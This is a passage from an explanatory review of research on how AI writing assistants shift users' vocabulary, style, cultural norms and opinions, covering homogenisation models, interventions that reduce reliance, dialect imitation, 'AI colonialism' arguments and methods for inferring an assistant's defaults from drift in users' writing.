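The researchers say their findings contradict the claim by Sourati and colleagues that writing is becoming more uniform. Vocabulary within CHI papers became almost 19% more varied after 2023, on a measure that adjusts for length. But each paper can become more varied while the papers become more alike, if every author adopts the same large vocabulary. Sourati and colleagues found both changes in their data.

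Kosch and colleagues tested similarity between papers directly by sampling 25 papers per year and measuring the share of four-word sequences that appeared in more than one. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The increase is small, and its timing doesn't fit an effect of language models. This result doesn't rule out convergence in grammar, which shared phrases would not capture.

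Some marker words were common only briefly. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 1.23 between 2022 and 2026. Anyone relying on "delve" to detect AI use would wrongly conclude that authors had stopped using AI assistants. The list used by Holzwarth and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because it also contains hundreds of other words, including ordinary ones such as "these".

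### What happens if writers and models keep learning from each other

Most published papers now show signs of assistance, and developers may train future models on them. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled this loop mathematically. They represent a writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as how often a request starts with "kindly" and how often with "please". In the main version, a writer's style changes after each round of using an assistant:

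new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style]

Here α is how quickly the writer adapts, and λ is how strongly they conform to the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The writer's preferred style never changes. Suppose Writer A prefers "kindly" in 80% of requests, the model uses it in 10%, and λ is 0.5. A's use then moves toward 45%, halfway between the two. If α is 0.2, each round covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so A's use falls from 80% to 73% after one round and to 67.4% after two.

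The model's own style may stay fixed or change with retraining. When developers retrain it on its users' writing, its new style is a weighted average of its old style and the users' current styles. A third version gives each user a personalised model that also learns from that user. The table adds a Writer B, who prefers "kindly" in 20% of requests, and shows where both writers end up when λ is 0.5:

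| Type of assistant | Writer A | Writer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Shared model, fixed at 10% | 45% | 15% | 30 |
| Shared model, retrained on both writers equally | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Model retrained only on its own user | 80% | 20% | 60 |

When all writers conform equally, retraining the shared model changes only the style they gather around. The gap between them ends at 1 − λ times its original size whether or not the model is retrained. Differences vanish completely only in special cases, such as when everyone conforms fully to a fixed model. In the simulations, diversity dropped quickly, reached its lowest point after about five rounds, recovered a little and then levelled off. A round has no fixed length, so these results can't be converted into years.

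Retraining also erases the assistant's original default. In the table, the retrained model starts at 10% and ends at 50%, the average of the two writers' preferences. This follows from the assumption that users' writing is the only new training text and gradually replaces everything older. If developers keep the older text in the training set, the original default should keep some influence.

If A conforms strongly (λ = 0.8) and B only slightly (λ = 0.2), the retrained model settles at 32%, much closer to B's preference than to A's, because people who resist the assistant put more of their own style into its next training set. A ends at about 42% and B at about 22%. This matters for non-native writers because, if the heavier use of assistants outside the English-speaking countries means stronger conformity, the shared norm would move toward the preferences of English-speaking authors, even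 if the original model had no bias.

Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose how much to conform. Conforming makes a writer easier to read but means giving up some of their preferred style. Each writer also benefits when others sound different from them. Writers ignore the benefit their own distinctiveness gives others, so they conform more than would be best for the group. The main proof assumes that writers differ from the model in unrelated ways. If two writers have the same habits, one of them conforming can make them sound more different, which may benefit the other.

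The researchers chose their parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The assumption that writers move part of the way toward a model has the most support, because writers did so in the experiments with suggestions and drafts. But those experiments measured texts written with help, while the equation describes a style that the writer carries into the next text. The evidence for such lasting change is thinner. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts after its release.

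The model's more reassuring predictions depend on writers' preferred style staying fixed, and there seems to be no evidence that it does. Young scientists learn what good prose sounds like from published papers, many of which now come from authors who use AI assistants. If each generation took the previous generation's assisted style as its own preference, the 60-point gap in the example would fall to 30, then 15, and continue toward zero.

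The retraining loop also lacks direct evidence, and the history of "delve" suggests that it is incomplete. Models retrained on papers from 2024 would have seen the word far more often than before, so the loop alone would predict that it stayed common. But at CHI, its use was back to its old level two years later. Authors may have learned to delete the word because it was notorious, but Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that newer models had stopped producing it. If they are right, developers can change a default faster than feedback from writers does, and the equations have no term for developers' decisions.

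## Attempts to weaken the pull, and the dispute over whether it does harm

Developers can try to protect users' own style by making people more careful about accepting suggestions or by making the suggestions fit the user better. Experiments so far offer modest support for the first approach and mixed results for the second. Researchers disagree about how much protection writers need, because an assistant that changes a second-language writer's style may also help that person write faster and reach more readers.

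### Showing users the assistant's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the India–United States autocomplete experiment to test a simple intervention. The 73 participants in India and 76 in the United States all wrote with inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Each did two of the original four writing tasks: the one about a food or festival, and either the one about a public figure or the leave email.

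Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers asked each question at least ten times and used the average or most common answer. The chart showed family, friends and work as very important to the AI, religion as not very important and politics as not important at all. It also showed that the AI somewhat trusted strangers and preferred freedom to security. None of these answers mentioned the West, so the chart did not warn participants about cultural bias.

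The baseline group answered the same 15 questions about themselves and then wrote without seeing the chart. The other three groups saw it at different points or in a different form:

| Condition | AI reliance, all | India | United States | Average similarity between essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, then writing (baseline) | 0.364 | 0.510 | 0.219 | 0.531 |
| Chart, then writing, then survey | 0.238 | 0.357 | 0.113 | 0.462 |
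| Survey, then chart, then writing | 0.297 | 0.412 | 0.195 | 0.581 |
| Survey, then chart with the user's own answers, then writing | 0.322 | 0.482 | 0.178 | 0.596 |

Reliance was about a third lower in the group that saw the chart before writing and took the survey afterwards. The other two reductions were not statistically significant, though the paper's headline 20% reduction is an average of all three. Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison with people's own values to work best, but it had the smallest effect. They suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person and so more trustworthy, or a bar chart may have oversimplified people's values.

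The order of the tasks complicates the main result. The group with the large reduction had seen the chart, but unlike the baseline group, they also had not just answered 15 questions about themselves. The survey may have made the baseline group tired or impatient, and so more willing to accept help. The group that took the survey and then saw the chart provides a cleaner comparison, and its reduction, from 0.364 to 0.297, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

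The significant result is also fragile because the test treats each person's two texts as independent. If people's reliance on the assistant in one text correlated with their reliance in the other at about 0.4 or more, the result would miss the researchers' own threshold for significance. In an appendix, they report that a test of all four conditions together showed no significant difference in reliance (p = 0.127). The chart is therefore worth testing again but is not yet an established remedy.

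In the group with the large reduction, reliance was 30% lower than the baseline among Indians and 48% lower among Americans. The Indians' reduction was larger in percentage points, at 15 against 11. With about 20 people per country in each condition, the experiment is too small to show which country responded more. The published confidence interval for the Indian reduction, 29.6% to 30.7%, is far too narrow, since the reported standard deviations imply a range from about 4% to just over 50%. Even after seeing the chart, the Indians took a larger share of their text from the assistant than Americans who had not seen it.

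### Did the writing itself change?

People who saw the chart before writing accepted 7.7% of suggestions on average, against 8.7% in the baseline group, a difference that was not significant. The researchers infer that these participants lowered their reliance mainly by adding more of their own words. Their reading of the essays supports this, as they found personal or specific details in 60% of this group's responses and 39% of the baseline group's. One participant wrote about a cornbread recipe that most of the women in a small town had wanted. The leave emails remained vague in every condition, usually giving "family emergency" or "personal matters" as the reason.

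The embedding scores are harder to interpret. Essays were less alike in the group with the large reduction, but in the other two groups they were more alike than in the baseline group, even though reliance was slightly lower in those two groups. Gao and colleagues tested only for a decrease in similarity and report no significant decrease in these two groups. The same method would have shown a large increase if they had tested for one. However, the method again treats overlapping pairs of essays as independent, and the mix of topics may also have mattered. Participants received their topics at random, and a group that happened to write more leave emails would probably have a higher score because such emails resemble each other.

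Using less AI text therefore doesn't necessarily make writing more distinctive. The experiment also can't show whether the chart reduced drift toward American prose. The similarity scores combine Indian and American writers, and nobody wrote without suggestions, so there is no unaided Indian writing to compare the essays with.

If the effect is real, people were probably not spotting the listed values in the suggestions. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the 21,557 suggestions and found that, for each value on the chart, most were unrelated to it. About 30% supported the importance of family, but fewer than 2% supported or opposed the importance of religion. A general reminder that the assistant has a point of view may have been enough to make people more careful. Since participants wrote straight after seeing the chart, the results don't show how long such a reminder would work.

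### Warnings and deliberate friction

Sakai and colleagues propose that email assistants tell users when a draft departs from their usual style, and slow them down when a large shift is likely. They did not test either idea. They cite Gao and colleagues' chart as support, but that chart appeared once, before anyone had written anything, so it was not feedback on a particular text. A useful warning about style would also need a reliable record of how the user writes without help.

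Gao and colleagues review research on decisions made with AI advice. In that research, explaining the AI's recommendation did not reduce over-reliance by itself, and sometimes increased it by making people trust the AI more. People relied on the advice less when something made them think actively about it. A writing assistant could encourage such thinking by requiring users to write a rough draft before it offers any text. Gao and colleagues doubt that explaining every suggestion would work, because the explanations would interrupt writers, who might ignore them.

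The autocomplete and email experiments included mild friction, since people had to type a character between accepted suggestions or confirm an email before submitting it. These steps may have reduced reliance a little, but neither study had a comparison group without them, and people still kept much of the assistant's wording.

Giving people a reason to write for themselves may work better than putting obstacles in their way. In the pitch-writing experiment by Jo and Raghavan, people who had a chatbot copied less of its text when they could earn a bonus for originality. This approach is more promising for essays and creative work than for office email.

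### Locale settings and profiles

Another option is to change the default for each user. Sakai and colleagues suggest that an assistant could adjust how direct and polite its drafts are by asking about communication style during setup, using the locale setting or learning from the user's earlier edits. They did not test these methods, but in their experiment, the average style of the emails stayed close to what people wrote unaided when the draft suited the writer's country.

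A country setting might therefore preserve a group's average style, but it would do less to preserve each person's own style. The email study suggests that colleagues with different habits sent similar emails when they started from the same draft. Telling the assistant the user's country also does not guarantee a suitable style. In the Sarvam-M trial, this changed the subjects of the suggestions but did not bring the essays closer to unaided Indian writing.

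Sakai and colleagues also warn that automatic adaptation could stereotype users or guess their background wrongly, while asking them to configure everything creates extra work. The names of the settings can also imply a ranking. One interviewee in a study of Black Americans' experiences with writing tools suggested a "writer's mode" and an "academic mode", then withdrew the idea because the labels would still imply that only standard English is suitable for academic work.

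### When an assistant imitates the user

An assistant that imitates a sample of the user's writing would not need to guess their culture. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tried this informally in *Should AI Mimic People?*, a study that combined interviews with observed writing sessions. The 13 participants, many of whom used features of African American English, spent three minutes typing a piece of gossip as they would text it to a best friend. The researchers then gave this text to ChatGPT and asked for ten more sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

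When one participant wrote about rumours that a young rapper had died, ChatGPT's continuation offered to "give you the 411" and compared the story to "one of them thriller movies". Participants' opinions of such continuations varied. One gave ChatGPT an "A for effort", though she said it didn't sound like her. Another called its attempt "almost disrespectful" and said it seemed to draw on the speech of Black characters in 1970s films. She also objected to a machine using her community's language and making assumptions about her from a few lines.

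This was not a controlled test of style matching, and the rumour suggests that at least that session took place in 2023. Newer models may imitate a sample more accurately, especially if they have months of someone's writing instead of a few lines. But a better imitation might trouble some participants more, because they wanted African American English to stay within Black communities. Others wanted an assistant that could use it. The woman who objected most strongly thought an assistant should perhaps be able to reply in African American English, provided that it avoided stereotypes.

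Much of the participants' frustration was with software that didn't recognize their language. They complained that autocorrect changed their slang and that word processors marked Black people's names as mistakes. One said the software "wasn't built for us". An assistant could leave such words alone without producing them itself, which would answer many of the complaints with less risk of caricature than generating the dialect.

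A larger experiment also found that imitation can be unwelcome. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, which is common in LGBTQ+ communities in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They could accept an AI agent's answer or rely on their own memory. The agent used standard American English for one video and the participant's own variety for the other.

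Participants did not talk to a live model. For the dialect version, the researchers had GPT-4 translate standard phrases and kept ten that at least four out of five reviewers recognised as African American English. The main analysis covers about 400 people in each group who noticed the difference between the two agents.

Speakers of African American English trusted the standard agent slightly more (d = 0.19), accepted its answers slightly more often (d = 0.12), and were less frustrated by it (d = 0.21). When asked to choose between the agents, they preferred the standard one by a wider margin (d = 0.44). Speakers of Queer slang had no clear preference. They felt more personally connected to the agent that used their slang, but also found it more frustrating.

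The comments suggest several reasons for these results. Some people thought the dialect sounded like a joke, and one particularly disliked the idea if the programmer was not Black. Another said the agent seemed unable to speak "proper English", which may reflect prejudice against the dialect more than a flaw in the imitation. But others said it was more fun or sounded more like them.

These findings apply only partly to writing assistants. A factual quiz may make people expect a formal voice, and the agent in the experiment was speaking to the user, whereas a writing assistant supplies words that the user will send under their own name. Someone may dislike a machine that addresses them in their dialect and still want it to preserve that dialect in a message to a friend. Still, the experiment shows that developers shouldn't assume users will prefer an assistant that sounds like their community.

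### The charge of AI colonialism

Agarwal and colleagues call the change in Indian writing a form of "AI colonialism". They draw on the idea of neocolonialism, in which Western nations control former colonies indirectly through economic, political, cultural or technological power. In their account, Western technology companies pay workers in poorer countries very little to label training data, then sell products built around Western norms. The effect on users' writing worries them more than bias inside a model, because it persists even when a person decides which suggestions to keep.

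They also warn of "cognitive imperialism". They argue that writing is closely tied to thinking, so constant suggestions from one culture could make its norms seem like the only correct ones. Over time, people might come to see their own culture as inferior. Text written with the assistant could also enter the training data for later models and strengthen the same bias. Agarwal and colleagues add that companies are making smaller models from today's large ones to run on phones and laptops. These could stay in use with the old biases after developers correct the originals.

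Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which suggestions from an opinionated model shifted users' attitudes on social issues, so an assistant can affect more than wording. But their own experiment lasted a single session and did not measure whether participants' values or opinions of Indian culture changed. It also gave only weak evidence that Indian participants' essays moved toward specifically American prose. The claims about wages and corporate power need economic evidence, which a writing experiment can't provide.

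Sakai and colleagues found that drafts in a Japanese style shifted Americans' emails as well, and they conclude that an assistant's influence may extend beyond populations shaped by colonial relations. People seem to keep whatever wording they receive, which suggests that the effect doesn't require a colonial history. But this doesn't show that unequal power is irrelevant. The researchers gave everyone drafts in both styles, whereas in ordinary use a small number of companies choose the default and users in other countries have little say in it.

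Those companies' products may not actually be spreading American habits. Agarwal and colleagues expect Western-biased email suggestions to encourage a direct, informal tone that could offend a superior in a more hierarchical culture. The email study only partly supports this, because the models' typical English drafts were probably more deferential than Americans' own emails. The companies may instead be spreading a style particular to AI models. If so, "Westernisation" would be the wrong name for it, though people could still object to a few companies having so much influence over how everyone writes.

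### The case for second-language writers

People who write in a second language may have good reasons to accept the change. Agarwal and colleagues themselves note that suggestions are more useful to non-native writers of English than to native ones. In their experiment, suggestions saved Indian participants time and may have helped them find English words. But the study did not test whether readers found the essays clearer or more persuasive.

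In interviews by Basoah and colleagues, participants gave examples of how writing tools can improve access. One woman said her parents, whose first language is not English, dictate messages to business vendors, and that underlined words help them notice when the software has transcribed their accented speech incorrectly. She also thought a text generator could help job applicants get past automated screening. Another participant said the tools could help Black people communicate confidently with people around the world. These are personal accounts and expectations, not measurements of how many people found work or customers.

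A writer may want to adopt the reader's norms. An engineer in Pune applying to a company in Chicago might choose an American style without any software, and an assistant would make that easier. The experiments rarely distinguish this choice from an unwanted loss of style. The India–United States study specified no reader for three of its four tasks, and the fourth was addressed to a boss whose nationality was not given. A better test would ask writers who they were addressing and how they wanted to sound, then have readers of that kind judge the texts without knowing which ones involved AI.

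Even a deliberate choice can be a response to unfair pressure. One participant in the interviews said people use Grammarly, a program that corrects and rewrites text, to sound "a little bit more intelligent". She added that the result makes the writer sound like "an American person, or like a Caucasian person". She did not equate being American with being white, but said some people did. She also thought readers might look down on people who did not write in the expected way. An assistant can protect a writer from that prejudice without reducing it, and may reinforce it if fewer readers encounter other kinds of English.

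### What evidence can settle, and what it cannot

Several parts of the dispute can be tested. Researchers could follow people for months to see whether their unaided writing or their opinions change. They could measure whether second-language writers get more replies or job interviews with an assistant, and whether those gains depend on adopting an American style. They could also test whether warnings or personal settings reduce drift without making the assistant less useful, since lower reliance is not always an improvement. Gao and colleagues say people should still be able to rely on suggestions, as long as the assistant doesn't override their identities. But the chart could also discourage someone from accepting a phrase that would have helped.

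Other questions concern what companies and societies owe writers. One is whether a company that sells the same assistant in India and the United States must make it equally good at both kinds of English. Another is who should decide whether a machine may use a minority dialect, since its speakers disagree. Societies would also have to decide whether variety in writing is worth protecting when individual writers gain by adopting the common style.

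People who agree on a measurement can also draw opposite conclusions from it. Agarwal and colleagues treat the Indian participants' heavier use of suggestions as a reason for concern, while someone who stresses the benefits could say it shows how much Indian users value the help. Measuring reliance more precisely would not settle that disagreement, but it would help to know whether those writers would keep the changes after seeing their essays with and without the suggestions.

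## Can the drift reveal an assistant's cultural defaults?

A developer has to know an assistant's cultural leaning before correcting it, and outsiders often see only the texts that users produce. If those texts have drifted toward the model's default, it may be possible to infer the default by measuring the drift. This method gives roughly the right answer for the Japan–United States emails, but it requires information that ordinary text doesn't contain. Anyone with access to an assistant can usually learn its default more easily by having it write something.

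### A simple mixing model

Suppose that a finished text is a blend of what the user would have written alone and what the model would have written by default, in proportion to AI reliance. Then:

drift = reliance × (model default − baseline)

Rearranging the equation gives the default:

model default = baseline + drift ÷ reliance

If a group's baseline is 4 politeness markers per 100 words, its drift is 3 and its reliance is 0.5, the model's default is 4 + 3/0.5 = 10.

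The mixing equation is an illustration, not an established law of assisted writing, but it closely resembles a published formula. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) model what happens when an assistant edits people's social media posts. They score opinions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the assistant turns an opinion x into m·x + (1 − m)·ν. Here ν is the "neutral point", the only opinion the assistant leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is the strength of the pull toward it. The average change is (1 − m) × (ν − average original opinion), which is the mixing equation with different symbols. They use this linear form in their proofs, but their simulations use curves estimated from real edits.

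Working out an assistant's defaults from the drift requires three pieces of information, including a baseline from random assignment, because people who choose to use an assistant may write differently from other people even without it.

Another is reliance, for each group and preferably for each writer. Suppose the model default is 0 markers. One writer normally uses 2 and takes 80% of her text from the model. Another normally uses 10, dislikes the suggestions and takes only 20%. Their scores fall by 1.6 and 2.0, an average of 1.8. With an average baseline of 6 and an average reliance of 0.5, the formula gives a default of 6 − 1.8/0.5 = 2.4 instead of 0. The error occurs because the writer who was furthest from the model also used it least.

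Finally, the measure must score a blend of two texts at the weighted average of their separate scores. The number of markers per 100 words does this, but the type-token ratio doesn't, because a user who uses ten adjectives and a model that uses ten others can together produce a more varied text than either would alone. So although Indian writers used a more varied vocabulary with GPT-4o's suggestions, the model's own vocabulary may not have been more varied than theirs.

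### An asymmetry without an American default

We can also run the mixing model forwards to check what a published result implies. In the autocomplete experiment, suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones (d = 0.22) than they brought American essays to unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12). Agarwal and colleagues linked this to Western bias in the model, but an assistant that favours neither country can produce the same pattern.

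Imagine a map of writing styles with the average unaided American essay at (0, 0) and the average unaided Indian essay at (10, 0). The first coordinate runs from American to Indian writing. The second measures something that neither group does unaided, such as the machine register. Put the model default at (5, 5), about 7.1 from each group, and apply the reliance measured in the experiment, 0.53 for Indians and 0.42 for Americans:

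| Group | Unaided | With suggestions | Distance from the other group's unaided essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | (10, 0) | (7.35, 2.65) | 10 → 7.8 |
| Americans | (0, 0) | (2.1, 2.1) | 10 → 8.2 |

In this example, the Indians end up closer to unaided American writing than the Americans do to unaided Indian writing, only because the Indians took more text from the model. The two groups also converge, with the distance between them falling from 10 to 5.3 when both use assistance.

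The example reproduces the direction of the published asymmetry but not its size. The Indians close 2.2 points of the distance and the Americans 1.8, a ratio of 1.2, compared with about 1.8 for the published effects. At these levels of reliance, a default equally far from both groups could not give a ratio above about 1.26. The comparison is loose because the published effects come from similarity scores, not distances on a map. The rest of the asymmetry may also be due to chance, because the two published effects differed by only about one standard error.

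Similarity scores can rise even when neither group drifts. If an assistant suited each country perfectly, giving Indians suggestions typical of Indian essays and Americans suggestions typical of American ones, neither group's average would move. But each writer's departures from the group average would shrink, to 47% of their former size for the Indians and 58% for the Americans. Some of those departures had also made the essays less like foreign ones, so shrinking them would raise similarity between the countries. If writers in both countries varied equally to begin with, Indian essays would again gain more similarity to unaided American essays than American essays would to unaided Indian ones.

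If the assistant's default is instead American, at (0, 0) on the map, the average American essay should stay at (0, 0) however much Americans rely on the assistant. Checking this requires each group's position before and after using the assistant, which similarities between pairs of essays don't provide.

### Working backwards from the emails

The email experiment gives a drift for each group, and the researchers knew which drafts had caused it. Dividing each drift by reliance estimates how far the draft's score lay from the group's unaided average, in markers per 100 words:

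| Writers and draft | Drift | Reliance | Drift ÷ reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, low-context | −3.70 | 0.869 | −4.26 |
| Japanese, high-context | +0.23 | 0.904 | +0.25 |
| Americans, low-context | −0.53 | 0.945 | −0.56 |
| Americans, high-context | +4.90 | 0.937 | +5.23 |

The low-context draft is 4.26 below the Japanese baseline and 0.56 below the American one, so the Japanese baseline should be about 3.7 above the American. The high-context draft is 0.25 above the Japanese baseline and 5.23 above the American one, which implies a gap of about 5.0. Both estimates concern the same unaided emails, so they would match if the method were perfect. The study's regression coefficients suggest a gap of about 3, which is also rough.

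The two estimates differ by 1.3 markers. The raw difference behind this gap had a standard error of 0.35, or about 0.4 after dividing by reliance, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The simple equation seems to omit something.

According to the table, the high- and low-context drafts were 5.8 markers apart based on the American emails but only 4.5 apart based on the Japanese ones. The appendix to the study by Sakai and colleagues gives average scores for the 54 candidate drafts, which set a minimum for the true difference. In every situation, the highest-scoring candidate had at least as many markers as Claude's draft from the Japanese prompt, and the lowest-scoring one had no more than GPT-5.5's draft from the English prompt. Over the nine situations, these Claude drafts averaged 11.89 markers and the GPT-5.5 drafts 6.57, a difference of 5.3. The researchers then kept the situations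 with the widest contrasts, so the drafts that participants saw must have differed by at least 5.3 on average, which is more than the 4.5 based on the Japanese emails.

The American estimate passes this check, but the Japanese one is too low by at least 0.8. The Japanese participants kept nearly 90% of the words in the drafts, yet swapping one draft for the other changed their emails by at most 74% of the difference between the drafts. A few added courtesies or deleted apologies could explain this, and translating the drafts and emails may also have narrowed the difference.

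The mixing model also implies that, among people who received the same draft, each additional marker in the unaided email should lower the change score by an amount equal to reliance. The regression coefficient was −0.93, and reliance averaged about 0.91 over the four cases. This is a good match, but noise in the single unaided email also pushes the coefficient toward −1.

The method put the drafts in the right order and estimated most distances to within a marker or two. But this test was easy because the finished emails were nearly copies of the drafts the calculation was meant to recover. Dividing by 0.9 barely enlarges an error in the drift, while dividing by 0.42, the Americans' reliance in the autocomplete experiment, more than doubles it.

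### Why ordinary text is harder

The calculation fails badly for content that users notice. Of the Indians who wrote about a favourite festival, 12.5% chose Christmas without suggestions and 13.9% chose it with them. Dividing this drift of 1.4 percentage points by a reliance of 0.53 gives 2.6, which implies that GPT-4o suggests Christmas about 15% of the time. But Christmas was the first festival it suggested every time. The sample was small, but the estimate's standard error of about 17 points is far too small to explain the difference. The writers ignored the suggested festival but accepted other words, so their reliance for the choice of festival was close to zero even though the assistant supplied about half of their text.

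People seem more likely to miss a cultural default in style than in a topic such as a festival. When Sakai and colleagues asked participants which of the two drafts felt more natural, 40% of the Americans said both did and another 22% preferred the high-context one. The Japanese were more sensitive to the difference, with 49% preferring the draft that matched their culture and 23% finding both equally natural. An analyst would therefore do better to examine style than topics, and better still to estimate reliance separately for each feature. That estimate requires a record of what the assistant suggested, which would already reveal the default.

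When a writer takes the idea from a suggestion but none of its words, their prose drifts even though reliance is zero, so the formula has no solution.

An assistant may also have different defaults for different users. GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave an Indian context, and the cues can be much less obvious than the name of a festival. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites research in which models inferred an author's identity from the choice of a few words. In the paper's own tests on medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, signs of identity in a user's writing biased the answers.

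When an assistant adapts in this way, the estimate of its default can match nothing it wrote. Suppose American writing scores 0 on some scale and Indian writing scores 10. The assistant starts at 0 and moves to 8 when it detects that the writer is Indian. If she takes equal amounts of text from before and after the switch, working backwards from her essays gives a default of 4, even though the assistant wrote only at 0 and 8.

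An assistant's default also varies with the task and the language of the prompt. An analyst who correctly inferred a default of about 8 markers from a set of emails couldn't tell whether the assistant was GPT-5.5 prompted in Japanese or Gemini prompted in English.

Even when the language is known, models from different companies share many habits. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the same student essays, all three moved the essays' embeddings in a common direction, into a region that no human-written essay occupied. The sizes of the changes differed, with the use of conjunctions such as "and" and "but" rising by 13% to 90%, depending on the model. But if two models shift prose in the same direction and one shifts it twice as far, heavy use of the weaker model looks just like light use of the stronger one. To distinguish them, an analyst needs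 features that the models change in opposite directions. *Voice Under Revision* found a possible example when it compared recent models, as Claude split sentences while GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged them.

The strength of a model's effect isn't a stable trait either. In Utami and Sasano's rewriting experiment, Gemma 3 tried to identify authors' native languages from abstracts rewritten by Qwen3 or GPT-4o. For abstracts from before 2016, GPT-4o's rewrites hid the native language more, lowering the F1 score by 0.187, compared with 0.146 for Qwen3's. For abstracts from 2023 onwards, Qwen3's rewrites hid it more, lowering the score by 0.263, compared with 0.198 for GPT-4o's.

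A machine style can also be mistaken for a Western one if the analyst measures only movement toward American writing. On the map of styles, the assisted Indian essays moved from 10 to 7.35 along the line from Indian to American writing. They also moved 2.65 in a direction that neither group had taken unaided. An analyst who measured only the first movement would miss the second and report Westernisation. The declining use of articles such as "the" in European scientists' abstracts may be a real example, because it brought their prose closer to a noun-heavy machine style but not to native English.

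Public text poses a further problem, because people read one another's assisted writing. In the opinion model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, users partly adopt the opinions they see, the assistant edits their next posts, and the bias accumulates. Suppose the average opinion on a 100-point scale is 50, the assistant's neutral point is 60, and each edit moves a post a fifth of the way toward 60. The first round of edits shifts the average post by 2 points. If people weight their original opinion at 10% and other people's posts at 90%, their formula gives a long-run shift of 6.4 points. A researcher who treated that shift as the effect of a single edit would divide 6.4 by 0.2 and put the neutral point at 82 instead of 60.

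In simulations on a real Twitter network, the long-run shift in opinions was up to 8.9 times the initial bias, depending on how stubborn the simulated users were. If writing style spreads in a similar way, the mixing equation would greatly overestimate how far a default lies from ordinary writing.

### A default in writing is not a value

Even a correct estimate would describe only how an assistant writes in a particular task. Before calling this a cultural value, researchers would have to show that it is consistent with what the model does in other tasks.

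Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a closely related question. They took human posts about subjects such as abortion, feminism and atheism and told models from five families to improve the writing while preserving its voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each post before and after editing, using classifiers trained on posts with known positions. They also separately prompted the models for a statement on each subject and scored those statements.

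The models' stated opinions correlated with the bias in their edits at 0.41, so differences in stated opinion accounted for only about 17% of the variation in editing bias. The models' stated opinions of atheism were favourable, but they tended to edit posts against it, so anyone who inferred those opinions from the edited posts would have got them backwards.

This was also easier than working from users' texts, because the researchers had every original and every edit, and no user had chosen between them. They did leave out edits that switched a post to the other side, reasoning that a user would be unlikely to publish them, but including those edits gave similar results.

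### Sampling the assistant directly

Giving the assistant the task and measuring what it writes is simpler than inferring its defaults from the drift in users' prose. Sakai and colleagues needed 54 drafts to compare three models in two languages, and collected them before recruiting any participants. Agarwal and colleagues could see GPT-4o's defaults directly in their logs, where "is pizza because" was among the most common suggestions for the food essay.

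Sampling a model's drafts takes much less effort than working backwards from the drift. Suppose single emails vary with a standard deviation of 3 markers and an analyst wants to estimate the model's default with a standard error of 0.2. Sampling takes 225 drafts, which software can generate in minutes. Working backwards at a reliance of 0.5 takes about 1,125 people writing with the assistant and as many writing without it, even if reliance is known exactly. At a reliance of 0.9, each group needs about 280 people.

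The analyst should sample the writing task itself and not a questionnaire, since models, as Gao and colleagues note, express values inconsistently.

Inline suggestions depend on what the user has already typed, so a few invented prompts aren't enough to test them. A better method is to take essays that people in several countries wrote unaided, cut each one off at several points and record what the assistant suggests next. This would show the assistant's initial default and how quickly it adapts to each group.

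### Where drift adds information

Product instructions can give an assistant a leaning that researchers wouldn't find by testing the underlying model. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain users' posts. They gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, along with the instructions X had published for the feature. Grok's statements supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones.

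The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. A test of Grok without the product's instructions could therefore have missed most of the effect.

But the researchers found this bias by sampling the feature's output, not by working backwards from users' posts. They could separate the effects of the individual guidelines because X had published them. If X had kept them secret, anyone with access to the feature could still have sampled its output, but they couldn't have learned which guideline was responsible.

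Drift becomes useful evidence when outsiders can't run the product, for example because it is an employer's internal tool or no longer exists. LinkedIn recently withdrew an AI feature for improving posts after more than two years. Nobody can sample the feature now, but researchers could compare the same users' posts from before its launch, during its use and after its withdrawal. If their style changed and then changed back, the feature would be a plausible cause. However, other assistants were available throughout, and without logs, outsiders couldn't tell which posts the feature had edited. The comparison would therefore be better evidence that the feature influenced users than of its exact defaults.

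Measuring influence is the better reason to study drift. A biased suggestion has no effect on the text if everyone ignores it, as happened with most of the Christmas suggestions. Abdulhai and colleagues collected essays on money and happiness that show how much one model's influence can vary, in this case GPT-4o mini's. In a plot of the embeddings, heavy users' essays formed a small, tight cluster apart from the unaided essays, while light users' essays were spread among the unaided ones. The two groups had chosen how much help to take, but sampling the model would not have shown the difference between them.

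Researchers would be able to identify both the default and its influence from logs of the suggestions that users saw and accepted. Companies hold these records for their own products. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data for studying certain systemic risks. But Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the act does not adequately protect people from the kind of bias they measured.

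### How to test for a signature

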